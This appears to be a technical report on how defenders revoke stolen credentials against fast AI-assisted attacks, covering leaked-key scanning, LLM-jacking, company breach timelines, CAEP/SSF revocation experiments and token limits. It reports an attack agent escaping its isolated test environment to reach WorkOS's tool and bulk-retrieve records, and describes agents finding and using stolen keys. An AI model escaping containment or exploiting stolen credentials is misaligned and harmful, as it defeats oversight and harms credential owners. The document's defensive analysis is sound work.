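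Researchers can measure how quickly attackers try leaked keys by publishing decoys, which look real but open nothing valuable, and recording how long it takes for someone to try one. To show that agents have shortened this time, they would have to publish many decoys in different places and compare the results with those from before agents came into use.

GitGuardian researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in old versions of the code or on side branches, and pointed a copy of the ARTEX agent at it. In some prompts they asked the agent to look for secrets, and in others they asked only for a general security assessment. The test was not meant to measure how soon an attacker would find a real leak, and it could not have done so because the researchers chose the repository for the agent.

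The copy of ARTEX in this test had no tool made for finding secrets, and GitGuardian concludes that general abilities such as running commands and fetching web pages are enough to find them. Of the roughly 45 agent-based attack programs that the company catalogued, counting copies and variants, only four include a dedicated scanner. A defender therefore can't assume that an agent built for another kind of attack will overlook a key in an old file.

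Attackers can find many leaked keys that still work. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than half a million working credentials in public repositories. About 200,000 of them appeared after push protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets GitHub recognises, was turned on by default. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a smaller but more dangerous group of 474 leaked keys for GitHub applications, some with administrator access.

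GitGuardian's retests showed that many leaked secrets still work years later. An attacker does not need to act quickly to exploit a key that has been public for four years. For old secrets like these, the main effect of agents is probably to make it more likely that somebody tries them at all, since one person can now search for and test far more secrets than before.

*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the campaign, in late 2026, lasted ten days, which works out to about one login every 17 seconds. No security team could revoke credentials by hand at that rate, but the total is fewer than three logins per server, presumably spread among many owners, so no single team would have had to. The figures show how widely the attackers could work, but not how quickly they used each login or whether its owner could have revoked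 it in time.

### Why access to AI models is worth stealing

Fadilpašić also reports that the victims paid for most of that campaign. This is probably because the attackers ran their agents on stolen model access.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its user connects it to an outside provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, which normally charges for each request. If the user connects it with a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill, and the provider's records point to the owner instead of the attacker. Security companies call this LLM-jacking. Arghire (2026) links a series of thefts of AI access tokens to it in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*.

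An attacker can use a stolen model key immediately, without any further break-in, whereas a stolen database password is valuable only if the data behind it is, and the thief may still have to find a buyer. But attackers don't depend on stolen keys. According to the FBI, the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because these models were cheap and partly because they showed no safeguards against this use. Stolen access should matter more to an attacker who wants an expensive model or uses a cheap one very heavily.

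A thief who wants many such keys can look for them in AI gateways like LiteLLM. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit AI Infrastructure to Steal API Keys* summarises Microsoft research on attacks against LiteLLM and two other tools, RAGFlow and Kestra. The attackers stole secrets, kept their access and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining is a similar theft because the owner pays for computing that someone else uses.

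Hosting platforms are also good targets because customers, including Vercel's, store model keys there as environment variables. On 30 October, Northflank (2026), a hosting company, told all its users to assume that an intruder had decrypted their variables. By 15:12 UTC, less than four hours after the first alert, several users had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

Northflank could not revoke those keys itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), Northflank asked customers to revoke them with the providers that had issued them and to check their AI usage and bills for anything unexpected. An owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives, after the thief has already run up the charges.

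### How quickly companies noticed

The security company Wiz counted at least nine affected platforms in October alone, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), a German report on the breach. Others followed in November. Four companies have published enough for a comparison: Northflank; WorkOS, which sells login tools to software companies; Apify, which runs web-scraping programs; and Airbyte, which copies data between its customers' systems. The details come from WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), Apify's *Security incident* (2026) and *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (2026) by Tricot, Airbyte's chief executive.

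| Company | What the intruder reached | Known dates | What the company revoked or replaced | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkOS | Contact details and summaries of customer conversations | First access 25 October, noticed 30 October | Credentials for the services connected to one internal tool | Outside access to that tool |
| Northflank | Customers' environment variables, including AI keys | Alert at 11:43 UTC on 30 October | Customers had to revoke their own keys with the issuers | Seven parts of the platform, until about midnight UTC |
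| Apify | Account credentials and data in some accounts | Access on 9 and 10 November, noticed 11 November | Internal secrets and some OAuth connections | Some users' links to GitHub and other services |
| Airbyte | Some of the credentials customers had stored | Access on 16 and 17 November | Long-lived credentials, in favour of short-lived ones | The cloud service, mostly until 19 or 20 November |

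The evidence that an agent was involved is strongest for the WorkOS incident, although it turned out to be an accident. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported signs of an AI-assisted attack program. A security researcher then came forward who had been testing the agent ARTEX when it escaped from its isolated environment and got into WorkOS's tool. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, and the researcher confirmed deleting the data. Airbyte believes, but has not established, that the attack on it was part of a wave that autonomous agents made possible.

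The WorkOS agent first got in on 25 October, using a weak credential meant for developers' own machines, but did not retrieve records in bulk until 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system only after this was finished. Revoking that one credential in the five days before the bulk retrieval would have prevented most of the loss, but nothing had alerted WorkOS.

Companies took hours or days to notice intrusions or confirm what had been stolen. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that an intruder first exploited Railway, a hosting company, at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and that engineers became aware of it six and a half hours later. The intruder decrypted the variables of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. Apify took about two days to notice its intrusion. At Defang, which helps developers put applications online, the visible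 activity lasted four and a half hours on 12 November, but the company did not confirm until 23 November that someone had copied its main database, according to Defang's *Security incident* (2026). The stolen production credentials stayed valid until Defang replaced them.

Detection (*D*) made up most of the exposure window at these companies. Automating the decision (*C*) would not have helped before something raised an alarm.

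Northflank had an alarm and responded quickly by the standards of the earlier cases. Its engineers reviewed the alert within a minute and changed the network rules after 19 minutes. Just under two hours after the alert, they told customers to rotate their secrets. An agent as fast as the one in the Microsoft case would still have taken its first data before the network rules changed. Northflank's timeline begins with the alert, so it doesn't show how long the thief had already held the keys.

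The claim that agents act faster than people can revoke credentials is therefore probably right for a team that waits for signs of misuse before acting, but it rests on few measurements. The five-minute figure comes from a single incident. The FBI's figure of under three hours, from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, covers only "some intrusions", and a well-prepared team could revoke a credential in that time. The problem is also not new. In the Drift breach, the thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes, before anyone at Cloudflare knew they were there.

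### Automatic revocation and its costs

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) recommends that organisations revoke compromised credentials automatically and have staff review the case afterwards. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The advice carries some weight because the FBI, unlike GitGuardian, has no product to sell. But it is a judgement about what the speed of attacks requires, not a measurement of how much harm automatic revocation prevents or how much disruption it causes.

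The disruption to an attacker depends largely on what triggers the revocation. When a working key appears in public code, the exposure alone can trigger revocation, so nobody has to wait for signs of misuse. A service that scans for its own keys and revokes them as they appear can cut off even a fast attacker if it scans first. The issuer is in a better position to do this than the owner because it can check a key against its own records. An owner would have to work out which leaked secrets were its own. *Public Secrets Monitoring* (McDaniel, 2026), which promotes a GitGuardian tool for that task, counts 28.65 million secrets leaked on public GitHub in 2025.

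Revoking a credential because of unusual behaviour is riskier, since most unusual behaviour is harmless. Suppose a company's agents use 2,000 credentials, and its monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each day. That is 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the company also has two thefts a year, catches both, and automatically revokes every flagged credential, 730 of its 732 revocations stop legitimate work.

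Acting on an alert before a person checks it would be worthwhile only if, in a real theft, it prevented at least 365 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. If each false alarm costs $500 in lost work, waiting for the check would have to add at least $182,500 to the cost of each theft. For keys in public code, if 95 of every 100 alerts are correct, the same calculation gives about $26.

Some credentials, such as a token that can publish software to millions of users, can do enough damage to justify revoking them at the first sign of trouble, even on the less favourable figures. If an agent only reads a public calendar, a person can check for a problem before revoking its credential.

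In its announcement, the FBI lists internet addresses that attackers have used, but tells organisations to vet them before blocking any, because a cloud provider may since have given an address to a harmless customer. A program that revoked every credential used from a listed address would skip that check and risk acting on false alarms.

Even after a real break-in, revocation can interrupt more than it protects. Apify revoked some OAuth connections as a precaution, although its investigation had not found that an attacker could use them. Its customers had to reconnect GitHub for each account and organisation. At Airbyte, some OAuth connectors were still unavailable in early December, more than two weeks after the attack. Chainalysis shut down key services after another November attack exposed all users' live tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials,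 Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). People made these decisions knowing that an intrusion had occurred, but an automatic system could cause similar interruptions when there had been none.

Companies such as GitGuardian propose automated rotation, in which software creates a new credential and delivers it to the programs that need it, so that work can continue when the old one stops working. This suits API keys, but if a user's OAuth grant has been revoked, software cannot consent to a new one on the user's behalf. A thief could also copy the replacement credentials, as in the Trivy case, and an automated system may expose new ones to the thief every time it runs.

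Apify has also reduced the number of credentials it would need to revoke after another theft. It now stores its users' API tokens only as hashes, which let it check a token but can't be used to log in. However, a platform can do this only with tokens that it checks itself. Airbyte, like an AI agent, has to present its customers' credentials to other services, so it has to store them in usable form, and a thief who gets into the store may be able to use them too.

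## An experiment on when a revocation takes effect

In most of the incidents so far, defenders took longer to notice a theft than to decide what to do about it. Once they decide to revoke a credential, the revocation still has to reach every service that accepts it. The time this takes is *P* in the formula for the exposure window, and the incident reports contain few measurements of it. Recent experiments measure parts of it under controlled conditions, and one shows that a revocation can appear complete while half the gateways still allow the revoked access.

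### How a revocation reaches another organisation

The sales manager's company has an identity provider, a service through which its staff log in to everything else. Other companies run the mail service and the customer database that her agent uses, and each keeps its own record of who is logged in. When her company cuts off the agent, it needs a way to tell those companies.

The Shared Signals Framework provides a channel for such messages. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way for cooperating organisations to share security events. With push delivery, the sender, called the transmitter, sends each message as the event happens, and the receiver acknowledges it. With poll delivery, the receiver checks for waiting messages at intervals.

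A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines what the messages mean. It began with a blog post that Tulshibagwale (2023) wrote at Google in 2019. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the most relevant message here, "session-revoked", which notifies the receiver that a particular session has ended. The message can also specify a combination, such as a user, a device and a company, and then it applies to every matching session. The specification covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents.

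CAEP has a separate message for reporting that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. Its standard credential types include passwords, certificates and login devices, but not API keys or OAuth tokens, so two organisations that want to report a stolen API key this way have to agree on their own type.

A session-revoked message reports a revocation that has already happened. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, instead defines a way to request one. A security tool or identity provider sends the issuer a user's identifier, and the issuer must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. Unlike the standard OAuth revocation request, this one doesn't require a copy of a token or the application's credentials.

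The issuer should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but it may report success without doing so, because services that check tokens locally would still accept them. The success code means only that revocation has begun. The issuer may optionally send back a session-revoked message when it has finished. The draft is also designed for revoking users' access, so it may not help with an application that acts in its own name, like those whose secrets the ARTEX attackers used.

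Anyone who steals the credential that authorises this request could log people out of everything. Parecki therefore recommends limiting each caller's credential to revoking access for that caller's own users.

### Few guarantees for those who adopt it

The OpenID Foundation approved the Shared Signals Framework (SSF) and CAEP as final specifications on 2 September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group*). The foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta in its announcement among the companies that had already adopted them (OpenID Foundation, 2025). Eight organisations, including Google, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SGNL, tested whether their products could exchange messages under the final versions (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*). Google Workspace's receiver was still in closed beta in September 2025 (Devicebase, *Available in closed beta*, 2025).

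These are large companies, but a list of adopters does not show what their products do when a message arrives. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements. A product has to support only one of three uses, so it can comply without handling session revocation. For products that do handle it, the profile sets no deadline for ending the session and requires no evidence that the session has ended.

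Even this profile is unfinished. The working group interrupted its public review in September 2026 to make changes, and it plans to start the review again, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A certification programme is also at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2026) record a plan to launch a beta version in March, with initial interest from vendors, and the Foundation's *Roadmap for certification* (2026) leaves the major platforms until a few early adopters have passed.

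Parecki's Global Token Revocation draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expired in August 2026.

### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, ask when a defender can say that a revocation is complete. They divide the path into six stages. (Their labels have nothing to do with *C*, the time to decide, in the exposure window.)

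| Stage | What has happened | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed message | The transmitter |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message, or collected it by polling | The transmitter and the receiver |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the message and stored it | The receiver |
| C4 | Every tool gateway concerned has stored an instruction to refuse the revoked access, and has sent a receipt | The gateways |
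| C5 | The revoked access has caused no further effects during a set period | The systems where effects would appear |

An effect is a change in another system, such as a new file or database row. Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. The stages in between show progress but do not determine whether the revocation is complete.

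A receipt from a gateway is not enough because the gateway may have let a thief's call through before the instruction arrived, or may still be carrying out a task it accepted earlier. C5 therefore requires someone to check the files and databases directly instead of relying on the gateway's responses.

The verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that the defender listed beforehand, so an unlisted gateway could still accept the revoked permission. The verdict also does not cover any derived access that a thief has set up.

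### Why C0 to C3 cannot settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the first four stages cannot know whether access has ended. Their proof compares two possible courses of events:

1. In both, the issuer records the revocation and sends a message, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. The records for C0 to C3 are identical.
2. In one case, the receiver passes the instruction to every gateway, and the gateways refuse all further calls.
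3. In the other, the link between the receiver and one gateway fails. That gateway keeps the permission it had stored, and a call takes effect.
4. The observer has the same evidence in both cases and so has to give the same answer. "Complete" would be false in the case with the broken link, and any other answer would fail to confirm the revocation that worked.

The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definitions. Its practical value is in showing that more detailed logs at the issuer or the receiver would not help, because they would still describe the wrong part of the path.

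An observer can establish that access has ended by collecting evidence from the gateways and the systems behind them, or by knowing beforehand how the gateways behave. For example, if every gateway refuses a permission that nobody has reconfirmed within the past minute, the observer knows that access ended at most a minute after the last confirmation, even without a receipt.

### Sixteen hosts and one broken link

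Liu and colleagues then built a system in which they could break that link. It ran on 16 rented servers in one Amazon cloud region. Eight were tool gateways, and the others included two receivers, a file service, a database service and Keycloak, an open-source login server that can send CAEP messages. Receiver A passed revocations to four of the gateways, and receiver B to the other four.

Each trial began with a real login session in Keycloak. The researchers logged out, Keycloak sent a session-revoked message to both receivers, and a test program then made 225 calls through the gateways using the revoked permission. Any call that got through would write a file or a database row, and the researchers counted these files and rows in the file and database services.

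To create the fault, they added a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its instructions to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the test program could still reach every gateway. A wider outage might have stopped the calls by itself and made the revocation look successful.

The researchers ran 30 blocks, each with three trials: one with normal delivery, one with the fault and one after they had removed the fault. Half the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault. Under normal delivery, the gateways refused all 6,750 calls. Under the fault, receiver B acknowledged and stored the message in every block, but its gateways still accepted 112 of the 225 calls per block. Every accepted call took effect, producing a total of 1,680 files and 1,680 database rows over the 30 blocks. After the researchers removed the firewall rule, the gateways again refused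 every call.

The share of 112 in 225, or 49.78%, results from how the researchers assigned the calls and does not measure how often revocation fails in practice. Before the experiment, they assigned the calls to the eight gateways in rotation, and 112 went to receiver B's four gateways. If receiver B had served only two gateways, the share would have been about a quarter. For the same reason, a second run of 30 blocks on newly built servers gave exactly the same counts. The second run shows that the result is repeatable, but it does not double the evidence about revocation outside the experiment.

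The experiment shows that working software can report a successful delivery while revoked access still causes real changes. Keycloak correctly recorded the message as delivered. The evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, including the rule that a gateway keeps a permission until it receives an instruction to remove it. They got the same count of 112 when they replaced their own gateway checks with Open Policy Agent, an independent program for access decisions. That test ran on a single machine, and they still wrote the code connecting its parts.

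Supporting both push and polling does not automatically repair the fault. In another test, receiver B collected its message by polling, and its gateway began refusing calls as soon as B had applied the message. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, the transmitter no longer keeps it pending, so a later poll would not return it. Liu and colleagues suggest triggering repairs when a gateway's receipt is missing, or keeping the message pending until the receipts arrive.

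They also wrote a monitoring program that collects the evidence for all six stages, and compared its rule with simpler ones on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated storage by the receiver (C3) as completion wrongly passed all seven incomplete revocations. A rule that treated the gateways' receipts (C4) as completion wrongly passed five, and the full rule wrongly passed none. Because the researchers chose the cases to exercise their own rule, the results illustrate these errors but don't show how common they are. The program keeps a recorded violation on file even if a late receipt arrives, because a gateway that starts refusing calls cannot undo the ones it has already accepted.

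### An agent that lost its access mid-task

In the main experiment, a program replayed a fixed list of calls, but a real agent might give up or try another tool after a refusal. So Liu and colleagues also ran an existing test agent, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini, on ten tasks involving files and databases. They let the agent make one tool call, then revoked its access before it received the result.

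| | Normal delivery | Receiver stores the message but does not pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls accepted | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made fewer calls under normal delivery largely because it tended to stop soon after a refusal. The two totals therefore don't measure how many calls a revocation prevents, and an attacker's agent told to keep trying might have made thousands of unsuccessful calls. It is more useful to compare the share of calls accepted, which was zero under normal delivery and 100% in the other case. Many of the 344 accepted calls changed nothing, and in two of the 18 runs with further calls, the agent caused no effects.

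The agent completed the task to the benchmark's standard in only 4 of the 60 runs, even though 20 of those runs had no revocation. A more capable agent could probably do more damage with the same number of accepted calls.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also report results that contradicted their expectations. They set limits on cost and performance, then compared ten ways of distributing revocations in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. They expected the best design to combine push delivery with an independent repair route that let a gateway get a missed revocation from other gateways or a shared log.

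When the simulation blocked 20% of deliveries, this design let through 0.9 revoked calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for checking a log at regular intervals. When it blocked 50%, the repair route needed 9.5 messages per gateway. The researchers had set a limit of 8.1, so the design failed their test, which required it to meet every limit at once. It still let through only 1.7 revoked calls, and an organisation worried about theft might gladly accept the extra messages.

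The other hypothesis was that allocating effort by risk, instead of evenly, would reduce harm by at least 30%. Over 204 runs of benchmark tasks, it did not improve either chosen measure by that much, and the estimates were slightly worse than for even allocation. They were uncertain enough that allocating by risk might help or harm elsewhere.

### How long revocation takes

The 16-host experiment tested whether a revocation arrived but did not measure how long it took. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measured the delay in a different design. Its broker is a server that makes changes to cloud systems on behalf of agents, so the agents hold no credentials for those systems. Every approval includes an epoch, and the broker fetches the current epoch from a central service every five seconds.

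After the researchers raised the epoch, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average to start refusing old approvals, and 5.2 seconds at most. These delays are expected with a five-second polling interval, since a change made at a random moment waits 2.5 seconds on average for the next poll, and up to 5, plus a little network time. Faster polling would shorten the delay but add load. If 1,000 brokers poll every five seconds, the central service has to answer 200 requests a second, and halving the interval doubles that.

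The 5.2 seconds apply to new requests. For each approved change in AWS, the broker obtains a temporary credential that lasts at least 900 seconds, the minimum AWS allows for the method the broker uses. If a thief copied a credential that the broker obtained just before learning of the new epoch, it could remain valid for about 15 minutes after the revocation. He and Yu limit what such a credential can do, but raising the epoch does not cancel it.

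*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a design that needs no revocation message. A main agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and each of its sub-agents must present a recent one with every request. When defenders stop the main agent, the heartbeats stop too, and services refuse all of its sub-agents once the last heartbeat is too old. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, access should end within 40 seconds if the clocks agree, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

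He describes this as 90 times better than OAuth, but he compares it with a one-hour access token that the service never checks with its issuer. When the network is working, the heartbeat would end access more slowly than a service that checks every token with the issuer and does not store the answers. Its advantage is that it also works when the service cannot reach the issuer.

In a test with a shorter time limit, five sub-agents made 48 more calls in the 11.9 seconds after Deochake stopped the main agent, then none. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid when the test ended. They made about four calls a second in both cases, so the recommended 40-second limit would allow roughly 160 calls. The design also fails if a thief copies the key that signs the heartbeats, which is then as hard to deal with as any other stolen signing key.

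A revocation takes effect almost immediately when the server that decides on it also enforces it. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a single gateway offered attacking agents decoy credentials and revoked the access of any agent that used one. It cut off three agents at their first use of a decoy and refused all 58 of their later requests. It also cut off a legitimate agent that held the correct key but tried the decoy instead. A company whose agent uses services run by several organisations cannot put them all behind one such gateway, so it still depends on revocation messages.

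### When a gateway receives no news

A gateway will eventually lose contact with the source of its revocations. It can then fail open, which means it keeps accepting stored permissions and risks serving a thief, or fail closed, which means it refuses requests and risks stopping legitimate work unnecessarily.

With push delivery, the gateway may not detect the loss, because a long silence is normal when there is nothing to revoke. The CAEP profile lets a receiver request a test message to check its connection to the transmitter. In the 16-host experiment, however, that test would have succeeded, because the break was between the receiver and its gateways. With regular polling or heartbeats, the gateway can detect a loss when an expected message doesn't arrive.

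He and Yu designed their broker to stop accepting approvals if it cannot reach the central service and its stored epoch expires, which takes five seconds. It did so in all 1,000 simulated cases. If it kept accepting approvals, an attacker who could cut it off from the network could keep using ones that defenders had revoked. However, any failure of the broker stops every change the agents try to make. He and Yu suggest a separate emergency route for human operators, but this would give attackers a reason to steal the operators' credentials too.

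Refusal also lets an attacker cause an outage by blocking the messages that keep agents working. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a gateway that checked every request and refused when it got no answer lost 20% of its availability when 20% of messages were blocked. In Deochake's simulation, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests when 10% of heartbeats went missing, because one recent heartbeat could cover several lost ones. But his simulation dropped heartbeats independently. In a real network failure, they may all stop at once, and every sub-agent would then lose access within about 40 seconds.

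Between these extremes, a gateway can accept stored permissions for a limited grace period and then refuse. In this hypothetical example, it loses contact three times in a year, for 2, 8 and 90 minutes:

| Grace period | Time agents are stopped in the year | Longest extra access for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 100 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 80 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

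Extending the grace period from 5 seconds to 10 minutes prevents two of the three interruptions. But the Drift thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases in about a third of that time. The company also can't assume that a theft and a loss of contact will rarely coincide, because a capable thief may be able to cause the loss of contact.

The company can set different grace periods for different actions. Liu and colleagues leave the choice to each application, but suggest that for high-impact work, a gateway could check each call directly or the system could pause new calls until the gateways' receipts arrive. The sales agent's gateway could rely on a stored permission for up to an hour when the agent looks up a single phone number, but check with the issuer again before the agent exports the customer list or creates a user. During a long outage, the agent could then continue most of its routine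 work, while a thief with its token could not copy the whole database in one request or create an account for later use.

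## Limiting a stolen token by time, number of uses or holder

Revocation messages and grace periods matter only after someone decides to revoke a token, and in the Drift theft nobody did so for at least 12 days. Until then, the only limits on a thief are those the issuer set in advance. The issuer can restrict how long a token works, how many requests it covers or who can use it, and can set up renewal so that using a stolen refresh token exposes the theft.

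### Calls per second times lifetime

Suppose the sales agent's access token is valid for *T* seconds, and a thief who can make *v* calls per second copies it *s* seconds after the issuer created it. The thief has *T* − *s* seconds left, enough for *v* × (*T* − *s*) calls. This is largest when *s* is zero, so the number of calls can never exceed:

*N* = *v* × *T*

At 50 calls per second, a stolen token valid for 300 seconds allows at most 15,000 calls, even if nobody notices the theft. If the thief copies the token at a random moment during that time, the average is 7,500.

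Parakhin (2026) argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that token lifetimes chosen for people are too long for agents, because agents can make many more requests before a token expires. With a token valid for one minute, a person making one request a second could make 60 requests, while software making 10,000 a second could make 600,000.

The speed in the formula is the thief's rather than the agent's, and a thief can make calls from many machines at once. A defender can control it only by limiting how many calls per second a service accepts for each token. If the limit is five, the 300-second token allows at most 1,500 calls. The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm, since one call may be enough to export a customer list.

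An access token's lifetime doesn't limit the total number of calls a thief can make if the thief also has a refresh token. With a refresh token that lasts 30 days, the thief can keep renewing the access token and make up to 129.6 million calls at the same speed. Shortening the access token's lifetime only makes the thief renew it more often.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that agents often need refresh tokens because their work can continue long after the user has left. A system described as using short-lived tokens may therefore also store a long-lived secret that can be used to obtain new ones.

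One alternative is to issue short-lived credentials without a stored refresh token. South describes SPIFFE, a framework in which a company's own infrastructure identifies a running program and automatically gives it a short-lived identity document. A thief then has no long-lived credential to copy, but one who controls the server could still obtain new documents in the program's name. The company must also control the infrastructure, so the method does not extend easily to services that other companies run.

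Short token lifetimes put more load on the issuer. If 10,000 agents renew every 300 seconds, the issuer handles about 33 renewals a second. With 60-second tokens, it handles about 167, and an issuer outage of just over a minute stops every agent.

### Counting uses instead of seconds

South suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, because expiry times work poorly for fast agents and a revocation may not arrive promptly. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, develops this idea by comparing it with a problem in computer hardware.

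Parakhin compares a token to a cached copy of a permission, and revocation to a change in the original. Each core of a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become outdated, so the hardware needs rules for correcting or discarding them. Some hardware notifies every cache immediately, some lets copies expire, and some lets a core use its copy until a set point, when it must fetch the current value. A cap on operations corresponds to the last method.

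His theorem states that an agent whose credential covers *n* operations can perform at most *n* more after the issuer revokes the credential, however fast the agent works. The proof is that an agent that has already used *k* operations when the credential is revoked can use only the remaining *n* − *k* before it has to ask the issuer for a new credential, which the issuer refuses.

The theorem covers only operations after revocation. If nobody has noticed the theft, a thief who can renew the credential gets another *n* operations with each renewal, just as with a refresh token. If the thief has copied only the capped credential and cannot renew it, the cap limits what the thief can do even if the theft goes unnoticed. The cap applies to each permission separately, so a thief with ten capped credentials can use each one up to its cap.

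Parakhin compared four strategies in a simulation that measures time in abstract units called ticks. In the first scenario, one sales agent makes 100 calls per tick. In the second, ten agents in a payment system pass permissions down three levels. In the third, an agent suddenly starts making 12 calls per tick, and a monitoring score triggers the revocation. The table gives the average number of calls that got through after revocation:

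| Strategy | Upper limit | Sales agent | Payments | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every holder | Speed × message delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Let the token expire | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Check at intervals | Speed × (message delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Cap the operations | The cap: 50, 60 and 100 in the three scenarios | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

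Parakhin emphasises the sales result, a 120-fold improvement over expiry. This figure follows directly from the settings he chose, because 100 calls per tick over 60 ticks is 6,000 calls, and the cap was 50. With a cap of 100, the improvement would have been 60-fold. All ten runs gave identical results, which shows that the program applied the formulas correctly but adds no evidence about real systems.

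In the payment system, the cap did worse than both notification and expiry, and its results varied most between runs. In the burst scenario, it let through 184 times fewer calls than expiry, but the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so none could expire. Checking at intervals did better than the cap. Parakhin acknowledges that no strategy is best everywhere and presents the cap as a reliable upper limit.

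He concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials. His results support adding a cap on calls more than removing the expiry date. A thief who makes one call a minute gets five calls from a five-minute token, but 50 from a token limited only by a cap of 50 calls. A capped credential with no expiry date could also still work after years in a thief's files, like the old Gainsight tokens. A token with both limits allows whichever number of calls is smaller.

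### What a cap costs, and who keeps the count

The agent has to get a new credential from the issuer each time it uses up its allowed operations. Parakhin puts this overhead at 2% of operations for a cap of 50 and 10% for a cap of 10. With a cap of 50, the sales agent needs 240 credentials in turn to update 12,000 customer records, one call each. If each credential takes a tenth of a second to obtain, the job takes 24 seconds longer.

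Issuer outages are also more likely to interrupt long tasks. At 50 calls a second, a 50-call credential lasts one second, so the agent stops almost as soon as it can't reach the issuer for a new one. It may stop halfway through a change, for example after moving a customer's contacts to a new account but before moving the orders. A larger cap makes this less likely but gives a thief more calls.

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own remaining uses and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. That works for an honest agent that has not yet learned of a revocation. A thief with a copied token has no reason to keep that count, so the service or tool gateway that receives the calls has to keep it.

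A cap on calls is harder to enforce when there are several gateways. If eight gateways each count to 50 separately, a thief can make 400 calls by using all of them. The company can instead allow six calls per gateway, for a total of 48, but the agent may then use up one gateway's share while the others are idle. A shared counter avoids both problems, but each gateway has to contact it on every call. The gateway could just as easily check with the issuer that the token is still valid, so the cap's remaining advantage is that it also limits thefts nobody has reported.

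If the server counts calls, it might reveal some of those thefts, because the thief's calls come out of the same allowance as the agent's. An agent that has made only 20 of its 50 allowed calls and finds none left has evidence that someone else used its token. Retries and software faults could cause the same mismatch, and the agent would need an accurate record of its own calls.

A cap on the number of calls applies equally to harmless and harmful ones. Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations and calls this an open problem. A company could set a separate cap for sensitive operations, such as one export per credential, and a higher cap for phone number lookups.

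### Tying a token to its holder

Unlike a bearer token, a key-bound token requires proof that the caller holds a particular private key. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standard that Fett (2023) and others wrote, does this as follows:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key.
2. When it asks for a token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the issuer ties the token to the matching public key.
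3. With each request, the agent sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key. The proof names the type of request and the address it is going to.
4. The service checks that the proof matches both the request and the public key tied to the token. If it does not, the service refuses the request.

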